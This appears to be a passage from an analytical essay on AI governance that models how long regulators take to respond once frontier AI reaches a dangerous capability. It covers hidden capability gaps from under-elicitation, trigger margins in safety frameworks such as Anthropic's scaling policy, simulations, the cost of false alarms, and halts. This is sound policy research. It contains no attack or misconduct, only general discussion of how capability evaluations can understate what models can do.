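The result is a probability distribution for the risk from each of the three sources. When an estimate gets too high, the software changes how the system uses its data, hardware or models. The "regulation" is therefore an automatic adjustment that involves no public authority.

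A forecaster can borrow the method's distinction between a hidden true state and a changing estimate of it. The method helps less with capabilities that nobody has elicited, because an ability the system never uses causes no surprising behaviour. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal which component is responsible. Their mathematical guarantees hold only under stated assumptions, and an illustrative example can't show how well the estimates would match real harm.

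| Response in the forecast | What it depends on | Does the regulator see the true hazard? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in Gan's unregulated path | Nothing | No | Ignores reactions that have already occurred |
| Fixed date, as in Plan A | The calendar | No | Same date whatever happens |
| True hazard, as in Gan's cap | Monthly chance of catastrophe | Yes | Nobody can measure it reliably |
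| Discovery of cheating, as in Gan's agreement | Inspectors' findings | No, only correct findings | No false alarms |
| Inferred risk, as in Banerjee and Raju | A system's behaviour | No, an estimate | Misses unused abilities |
| Observed capability | Published scores | No, usually a lower bound | Depends on elicitation and publication |
| Incidents | Harm that becomes public | No, only its effects | The danger may have begun earlier |

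For most forecasts, combining the last two rows is the best choice, because people can check both scores and incidents. The true-hazard model is still useful as a best case, since no real regulator could react faster than one that sees the danger immediately.

### What has moved governments so far

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the clearest case of a visible AI advance followed by official action.

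| Action | Days after ChatGPT's release | Earlier work it used |
|---|---|---|
| Italy acts against ChatGPT | About 120 | Existing European privacy law |
| China's rules on generative AI take effect | 258 | Earlier rules on algorithms and synthetic media |
| President Biden signs the executive order | 334 | Powers under the Defense Production Act |
| EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | 373 | A proposal from April 2021 |

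Italy acted fastest because its privacy regulator needed no new law. The EU's figure of 373 days is shorter than the time a new law takes, because the legislative process had begun more than two and a half years before the agreement. A forecaster should therefore check whether officials already have the necessary powers before choosing a response lag.

The table leaves out governments that didn't act, so an average of these delays would be too short. The delays are also measured to different end points, since China's rules had taken effect while the EU had only agreed on a text.

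In one hand-coded record covering 2015 to 2025, AI regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT to 1.00 a month afterwards. AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion in 2016, had prompted no obvious regulation. Regulation may have increased after ChatGPT because the public could use the technology. None of the four actions in the table followed a dangerous-capability evaluation.

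In the same record, the amount of news coverage didn't help to predict regulation once the analysis included how often people searched for AI online. Search interest predicted more favourable coverage, but coverage didn't predict search interest. The sharpest rise in regulation came when coverage was unusually positive, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only alarming news makes governments act. But the tests couldn't establish whether public attention leads to regulation or whether attention, coverage, capability and regulation were all rising together. The monthly rates imply only about fifty events in total, and most of the change comes from a single turning point.

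Most evidence about how governments react to incidents comes from other industries. American drug regulation followed mass poisoning by the medicine elixir sulfanilamide, and the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima changed nuclear regulation. These cases make a strong reaction to an AI disaster plausible. They don't show how often governments react to smaller incidents, because people remember the disasters that led to laws and forget the ones that didn't. The American aviation industry, by contrast, asked for federal safety rules itself, and Congress passed them in 1926.

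Events in 2026 show how quickly a weak measure can follow a proposal. On 5 August the AI Futures Project published four options for slowing the leading American developers, including a pause and a monthly limit on risk. In September Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, also called for slower progress. On 29 September, 55 days after the first proposal, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The order of events doesn't show that either proposal caused the accord.

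*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the accord as committing the companies to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model of three competing labs, the accord doesn't slow the race because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. The audits could reduce risk by making labs do more safety work, but even requiring every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety would lower the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. A common limit on research would lower it to 4.1%. The size of these effects depends on Gan's assumptions, but the example shows why a forecast shouldn't count every signed agreement as a response.

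### When concern runs ahead of capability

Officials and developers have sometimes acted before a technology could do the harm they feared. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model far weaker than ChatGPT, in stages because it worried about misuse. Voluntary AI rules also multiplied early. About 90% of the 634 programmes in a worldwide directory date from 2017 to 2019, although only 30% have a publicly mentioned means of enforcement.

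In 1975, biologists agreed on limits for genetic engineering at a conference in Asilomar, California. They were a small group of academics who worried about legal liability, and Congress was already considering legislation. AI companies have much more money at stake and operate in many countries, so Asilomar is weak evidence that they would restrain themselves.

Early action can address the wrong problem. The European Commission's AI Act proposal of April 2021 had no provisions for general-purpose models, and legislators had to write a new chapter after ChatGPT became popular. The original proposal still gave the EU a head start, because it already had a draft law and informed officials. In a forecast, an early measure could therefore shorten the delay before a later response, even if it does nothing about the danger itself.

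A false early alarm might also make people slower to believe the next one. There are too few cases here to estimate the size of that effect. A forecaster can model it by lowering the chance that officials act on later evidence and checking how much the response date moves.

### Turning the evidence into a response date

Modellers can combine the routes to a response by estimating how often each kind of signal appears and how often it leads to a measure. The values in this example are illustrative.

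| Signal | Signals a month | Chance that each leads to a measure | Measures a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published score above the trigger level | 0.5 | 4% | 0.02 |
| Serious public incident | 0.1 | 30% | 0.03 |
| Surge of public attention without an incident | 0.05 | 20% | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 0.06 |

At a constant rate of 0.06 a month, the median wait for a measure is ln 2/0.06, or about 12 months. If developers stopped publishing the relevant scores, the rate would fall to 0.04 and the median would rise to 17 months. If the rate stayed at 0.06 but only half of the measures changed what developers or users do, the median wait for an effective one would be 23 months. The assumption about the share of measures that are effective has the largest effect on the wait and the least evidence behind it.

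A full forecast should let the rates change over time. Incidents will probably become more frequent as more people use capable systems, and scores count only after they pass the trigger level. The forecast should also add the delay before a measure takes effect to the wait for a signal. That delay will probably be much shorter when officials can use existing powers. Because a serious incident usually causes a surge of attention, the table counts a surge only when no incident caused it.

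A weak measure may also change the chance that a strong one follows. Critics argue that voluntary rules delay binding law by making the problem look solved. Others point out that voluntary rules can work when they include independent monitoring and real sanctions. Because there is so little evidence from AI, a forecaster can run the model twice, once assuming a lower chance of further action for a year after each voluntary agreement and once assuming no change.

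## Calculating the time between danger and response

The danger date and the response date can now go into one calculation. All the inputs are illustrative, and the first version uses a single value for each:

- *G*, the hidden gap between a new model's first score and its potential capability, is 2 doublings.
- *d*, the time first-test scores take to double, is 4 months.
- *r*, the delay between a first test and its publication, is 1 month.
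- *R*, the response lag, is 12 months.

Officials start work when the published floor reaches the danger level. The calculation uses the trend in first-test scores as the floor because, at this pace, retesting older models hardly raises the best published score.

### The delay and the overshoot

Suppose the danger level is *L* doublings above the latest first-test score.

1. Potential capability reaches the danger level after (*L* − *G*)*d* months.
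2. First-test scores reach it after *Ld* months.
3. Officials see the result after *Ld* + *r* months.
4. The response takes effect after *Ld* + *r* + *R* months.

Subtracting the first date from the last gives

delay = *Gd* + *r* + *R*.

*L* has dropped out, so the delay is the same whether the danger is one year away or five. With the values above, the delay is 8 + 1 + 12 = 21 months. Perfect elicitation would remove only the first 8 of those months.

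Capability grows by 1/*d* doublings a month, so dividing the delay by *d* gives the overshoot:

overshoot = *G* + (*r* + *R*)/*d*.

| Doubling time | Delay | Overshoot | Potential capability relative to the danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 17 months | 8.5 doublings | about 360 times |
| 4 months | 21 months | 5.25 doublings | about 38 times |
| 12 months | 37 months | 3.1 doublings | about 8.5 times |

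Faster progress shortens the delay because first-test scores take less time to grow by the size of the hidden gap. It also enlarges the overshoot, because capability doubles more times during the 13 months of publication and response. Suppose the danger level is a time horizon of 64 hours. When the response takes effect, potential capability has reached about 2,400 hours if the doubling time is 4 months, and about 540 hours if it is 12 months. A forecast that reports only the delay in months would therefore make faster progress look safer.

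An *r* of 1 month assumes that officials believe a score as soon as they can read it. If they take another 5 months to believe it, the delay grows to 26 months.

### Adding a safety margin

Officials can set the trigger *b* doublings below the danger level. The response then comes *bd* months sooner:

delay = (*G* − *b*)*d* + *r* + *R*.

A margin of 2 doublings cancels the hidden gap but leaves a delay of 13 months. To remove the delay, *b* must equal the overshoot of 5.25 doublings, which sets the trigger at about 1/38 of the danger level. If the danger level is a time horizon of 64 hours, the trigger is 1.7 hours.

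Once the margin is larger than the gap, faster progress makes the response later. With *b* at 5.25, a doubling time of 4 months gives no delay, but a doubling time of 2 months gives a delay of 6.5 months.

Adding a margin also can't make the response start before today. If the latest published score is already 4 hours, published scores passed the 1.7-hour trigger about five months ago. The latest score came from a test run a month before publication, so potential capability reaches 64 hours in 7 months. A response that starts today takes 12 months, so it will finish five months late even with a larger margin.

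Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set an explicit margin in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without improved techniques. The company aimed to design tests that would trigger at one sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous model, and promised to test after every fourfold increase and every three months. In the worst case for the compute schedule, a model passes the trigger level just after one test and has nearly four times as much effective compute at the next, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 before the danger level.

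Better elicitation could easily use up that factor, since most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Anthropic reduced this risk by planning to test with close to its best elicitation methods. It also needed less margin for a delayed response, because it could stop its own training much faster than a legislature could pass a law. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's stress-testing team wrote that the models had been significantly under-elicited but were far enough from the thresholds that the risk of crossing them stayed low.

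Other margins are harder to put into the formula. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises Google DeepMind for referring to a "safety buffer" without describing it or explaining how it determines the frequency of tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, though it suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible for automated research. Without a fixed test, nobody outside the company can calculate *b*.

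An early trigger works only if some measurable warning sign appears well before the dangerous capability. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that nobody can predict the size of that interval or even show that it exists, because the warning sign and the dangerous capability might come from the same underlying improvement. If they did, even a trigger that seemed early would leave little or no time to respond.

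### Simulating the two dates

To include uncertainty, a forecaster can replace the fixed values with distributions. In this small example, each input has three equally likely values.

1. Draw *G* from 1, 2 and 4 doublings.
2. Draw *d* from 3, 4 and 6 months.
3. Draw *r* from 0.5, 1 and 3 months.
4. Draw *R* from 6, 12 and 24 months.
5. Use the same draws to calculate the danger date, (*L* − *G*)*d*, and the response date, (*L* − *b*)*d* + *r* + *R*.
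6. Count the response as in time if its date is no later than the danger date.
7. Repeat, and report the share of runs in which the response was in time, along with the spread of the delay and the overshoot.

These values have only 81 combinations, so a spreadsheet can list them all. A full forecast would use continuous distributions and thousands of random draws. The example assumes the danger is far enough away that the trigger is still in the future.

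With no margin, the response is late in all 81 cases because every term in the delay is positive. The median delay is 25 months, with a range of 9.5 to 51. More simulations would not produce an on-time response, so the result is informative only when officials add a margin or have another reason to act.

The table shows how often the response is in time with different margins. The last two columns link *d* and *R* instead of drawing them separately. In one, the fastest progress always comes with the fastest response, and in the other, with the slowest.

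| Margin | Trigger below danger level | Inputs independent | Fast progress speeds up the response | Fast progress slows the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 doublings | 4 times | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 doublings | 16 times | 21% | 11% | 22% |
| 5.25 doublings | 38 times | 42% | 48% | 48% |
| 8 doublings | 256 times | 74% | 89% | 67% |
| 10 doublings | 1,024 times | 89% | 100% | 78% |

The margin of 5.25 doublings removed the delay when every input had its central value, but it is enough in only 42% of cases. Large gaps and slow governments add more delay than small gaps and fast governments remove.

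The relationship between the speed of progress and the speed of the response matters most at large margins, where the remaining failures come mainly from fast progress combined with a slow response. That combination becomes more common if progress overwhelms governments or attracts investors who lobby against restrictions, but disappears if alarming progress makes governments hurry. At a margin of 8 doublings, the chance of a timely response is 67% under the first assumption and 89% under the second. There is little evidence for either, so a forecast should show results under both.

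The forecaster can find the most important input by holding one at its lowest or highest value and letting the others vary. If the margin is 6 doublings and the inputs are independent, the response comes in time in 51% of cases.

| Input held fixed | In time at lowest value | In time at highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Response lag (6 or 24 months) | 85% | 11% |
| Hidden gap (1 or 4 doublings) | 78% | 19% |
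| Doubling time (3 or 6 months) | 33% | 67% |
| Publication delay (0.5 or 3 months) | 52% | 48% |

In this example, the response lag affects the delay most, followed by the gap, but this order depends on the ranges chosen. At a doubling time of 4 months, one doubling of uncertainty about the gap adds as much uncertainty to the delay as four months of uncertainty about the response lag. A forecaster who knew the response lag to within a few months would therefore gain more by studying the gap. Faster publication barely shortens the delay here, though it would help more if developers kept results secret for a year.

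### Floor, middle or ceiling

Officials could act when the floor, middle or ceiling of the band reaches the danger level. In the ceiling example, the gap had a median of 2 doublings and a 95th percentile of 4.6, so these triggers correspond to margins of 0, 2 and 4.6 doublings. Officials could also act when they expect the ceiling to reach the danger level by the time a response could take effect. At the central values, this adds 13/4, or 3.25, doublings to the ceiling trigger's margin.

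| Trigger | Margin | Delay at central values | In time | Earliest response in the 81 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0 | 21 months | 0% | 9.5 months late |
| Middle of the band | 2 | 13 months | 0% | 0.5 months late |
| Ceiling | 4.6 | 2.6 months | 31% | 15 months early |
| Ceiling 13 months ahead | 7.85 | None; 10 months early | 74% | 35 months early |

The ceiling is less cautious than it sounds because it allows for what testers have missed but not for the time officials need to respond. The projected ceiling allows for both, but in some cases it leads to restrictions almost three years before they are necessary.

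### Missed danger and false alarms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this trade-off an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

If each month of late response does a fixed amount of harm, and so does each month of early restriction, the best timing depends on the ratio between the two amounts. Suppose a late month does nine times as much harm as an early one. Responding a month earlier then adds one unit of harm in every case where the response was already early and prevents nine units in every case where it was late. These effects balance when early cases are nine times as common as late ones, so the response should come in time in 90% of cases. In the simulation, that takes a margin of about 10 doublings, and some responses would then come almost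 four years early.

Volcano researchers have tried to put prices on both errors. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, score a warning system as

value = 1 − (*Cf* + *Mm*)/*M*,

where *C* is the cost of a false alarm, *f* the number of false alarms, *M* the loss from a missed eruption and *m* the share of eruptions missed. A perfect system scores 1, and one that is no better than never warning anyone scores 0. For Whakaari, a volcano in New Zealand, they assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a $20 million loss. That makes the average missed eruption cost $4 million, so a system that catches every eruption is worth having until it averages more than eight false alarms for each one.

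One study estimated that a warning system at Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, would have cut losses by about 90% despite 40 false alarms, because closing hiking trails does little harm compared with those deaths. But the study tested the Ontake forecast on a single eruption, and it acknowledges that the best alarm threshold is known only afterwards. It recommends a threshold that does reasonably well under many cost assumptions. AI has no comparable record of past disasters from which to estimate *m*.

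Caution also means giving up much more with AI than with a hiking trail. Gan estimates what customers lose if a lab first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version of this policy with the smallest loss spends 7.5 months on safety, and customers lose 4.1% of the value of AI services over five years. Under a version designed for less productive research, they lose 13% of the five-year value and all of the value over the first two years. That version leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Gan doesn't convert services and risk into a common unit, so someone else has to decide how much service is worth giving up to reduce the risk.

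A forecaster who can't defend a probability for each value of *G* can compare worst cases instead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) does this for rules on how labs divide their computing power. For each of 13 possible safety technologies, it measures a rule's regret, which is how much worse the rule does than the best rule chosen with full knowledge. It then selects the rule with the smallest maximum regret.

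The same method works for triggers. The other inputs stay at their central values, and *G* is 1, 2 or 4. If a late month is as bad as an early one, the maximum regret is 10.6 months for the ceiling trigger and 14.4 for the projected ceiling. If a late month is nine times as bad, the figures are 95 and 14, so the projected ceiling is the better choice. The result depends on how much worse a late month is than an early one, even though the calculation uses no probabilities.

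Officials who wait may learn more about the danger, a benefit these calculations leave out. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) discusses the equivalent problem in climate policy. Waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better when learning is slow and a tipping point may be near. Rapid AI progress with slow elicitation resembles the second case.

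Officials can limit how fast a technology scales up instead of halting it or doing nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who faces a company that knows at least as much about a technology's dangers and has more to gain from it or less to lose. Scaling up the technology reveals some dangers but can't be undone, while waiting reveals others but delays the benefits. They prove that a limit on how far the company can scale up in each period, revised as evidence arrives, gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. It is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later. The proof assumes that the regulator can observe the technology's level, which hidden capability makes difficult.

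A speed limit also reduces the margin a later trigger needs. If it lengthened the doubling time from 4 months to 8, the margin needed to avoid any delay would fall from 5.25 doublings to 3.6 (from a factor of 38 to a factor of 12). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly recommends that the government measure capabilities and use the results to adjust how much computing power companies must set aside for purposes other than advancing AI. Those measurements would also need good elicitation, or the limits would be too loose.

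### Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

Evidence from other warning systems is mixed. According to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes a 2009 analysis in which two economists found more tornado deaths and injuries in places with a higher recent rate of false alarms. But in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) judged the existing research on public responses to be incomplete and inconclusive.

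Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports a controlled experiment in which participants received advice on whether to salt roads before a possible freeze. In one version, 29 of 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms, and in another, 38 of 56 were. Participants who received more false alarms trusted the advice less and followed it less often, though the effect was moderate. However, Ardid and colleagues note that people still evacuate for tsunami warnings despite many false alarms. They attribute this to good communication and trust in the institutions that issue the warnings.

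*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this problem in workplaces. Designers set alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity so that they miss nothing. Most of the alarms are therefore false, and operators respond more slowly or not at all. An AI trigger set hundreds of times below the danger level encourages the same reaction.

Forecasters can use the delay formula to estimate the effect of lost credibility. If a false alarm makes officials take 18 months instead of 12 to respond to the next alarm, the extra 6 months cancels 1.5 doublings of margin at a doubling time of 4 months. Forecasters can account for this by increasing *R* after each early trigger that isn't followed by visible danger.

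People can check a tornado warning within the hour, but if officials restrict an AI model and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the restriction worked or was unnecessary. Some people will therefore see successful responses as false alarms. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends transparency to limit the loss of trust. Officials could publish the margin for an AI trigger in advance and explain that they expect to act before the danger is visible. They could also reserve the earliest triggers for measures that do little harm if they come too soon, such as extra testing.

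### When the response comes first

The delay can be negative, which means that the response arrives before the danger. One cause is a test that overstates what a model can do in practice. If scores are *o* doublings above real capability, the delay becomes

(*G* − *o* − *b*)*d* + *r* + *R*.

Naam estimates that benchmark trends exceed real performance by a factor of 33, which corresponds to an *o* of about 5. At the central values with no margin, this reduces the delay from 21 months to 1. With a margin of 5.25 doublings, which would otherwise have eliminated the delay, the response comes 20 months early.

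Barnett and Thiergart give a reason to expect some overstatement. Evaluators try to choose test tasks that a model must be able to do before it can do the dangerous one, so a model can pass every test and still fail at the dangerous task. This reasoning fails if the model can cause harm without the tested skills. If experts set the danger level as a test score, they have already allowed for any overstatement, and subtracting *o* would count it twice.

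Incidents and publicity can also prompt a response before a score reaches the trigger. In the response example, incidents and surges of attention together produced 0.04 measures a month. Suppose each measure takes effect six months after adoption. If the danger level is ten doublings above the latest first-test score, potential capability reaches it at month 32. A measure has to pass by month 26 to take effect in time, and the chance of that is 1 − exp(−0.04 × 26), or 65%. If only half of all measures are effective, the chance that an effective one passes by then is 41%.

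If the danger level is only four doublings away, the danger arrives at month 8, a measure has to pass by month 2, and the chances fall to 8% and 4%. The distance to the danger therefore matters here, although it did not affect the delay from the score trigger. A more distant danger leaves more time for unrelated events to prompt a response, but a measure passed early also has to stay in force until the danger arrives.

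### When capability keeps rising after a halt

A response may stop developers from training new models but leave existing ones in use. In the earlier example, developers paused just after the newest model's first test, and its gap kept closing along a curve with *G* = 2 doublings and *τ* = 6 months. On that curve, users reach a level *x* doublings above the first score after −*τ* ln(1 − *x*/*G*) months.

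| Danger level above the last first-test score | Users reach it with a halt | Users reach it without a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 4.2 months | 3.7 months |
| 1.5 doublings | 8.3 months | 5.7 months |
| 1.9 doublings | 18 months | 7.3 months |
| 2 doublings or more | Never | 7.7 months or later |

A halt that comes one doubling before the danger level delays the danger by only about two weeks. It prevents the danger only if the last model's gap is smaller than the distance left to that level. If *G* is uncertain and follows the distribution from the ceiling example, a halt three doublings short leaves a 21% chance that people eventually reach the danger level with existing models, and a halt four doublings short leaves an 8% chance.

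Those figures assume that a halt doesn't change *G* or *τ*, but researchers who can no longer train larger models might put more work into scaffolding. Regulators would find that work hard to stop, because much of it consists of short programs and text files and needs far less computing power than training. But researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas, the easiest gains may come first, and some methods, such as large teams of cooperating agents, may need stronger models. Past trends can't settle how a halt would affect *G* and *τ*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that nearly all the post-training enhancements in the data it uses date from 2022 and 2023, when new models were also arriving quickly.

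Partial limits have a similar weakness. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. At a doubling time of 4 months, such a model starts 2.25 doublings behind the newest one. On the same curve, nine months of better elicitation add 1.55 doublings to the older model's score, which leaves it only 0.7 doublings below the newest model's first score.

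A halt can cover more than training. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training, while keeping current, safe applications available. Whether the research restrictions would stop elicitation depends on which research counts as dangerous and whether inspectors can detect it. Regulators could also limit token budgets or withdraw a model from sale, but neither measure would affect copies people have already downloaded.

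The simulation should therefore continue past the response date. In each run, the forecaster can freeze the first-test trend when the halt takes effect, keep narrowing the gap for models that remain available, and record whether anyone reaches the danger level before the halt ends. If the halt lets people keep using current models, its timing should depend on those models' ceiling at the end of the halt, which could be years later.
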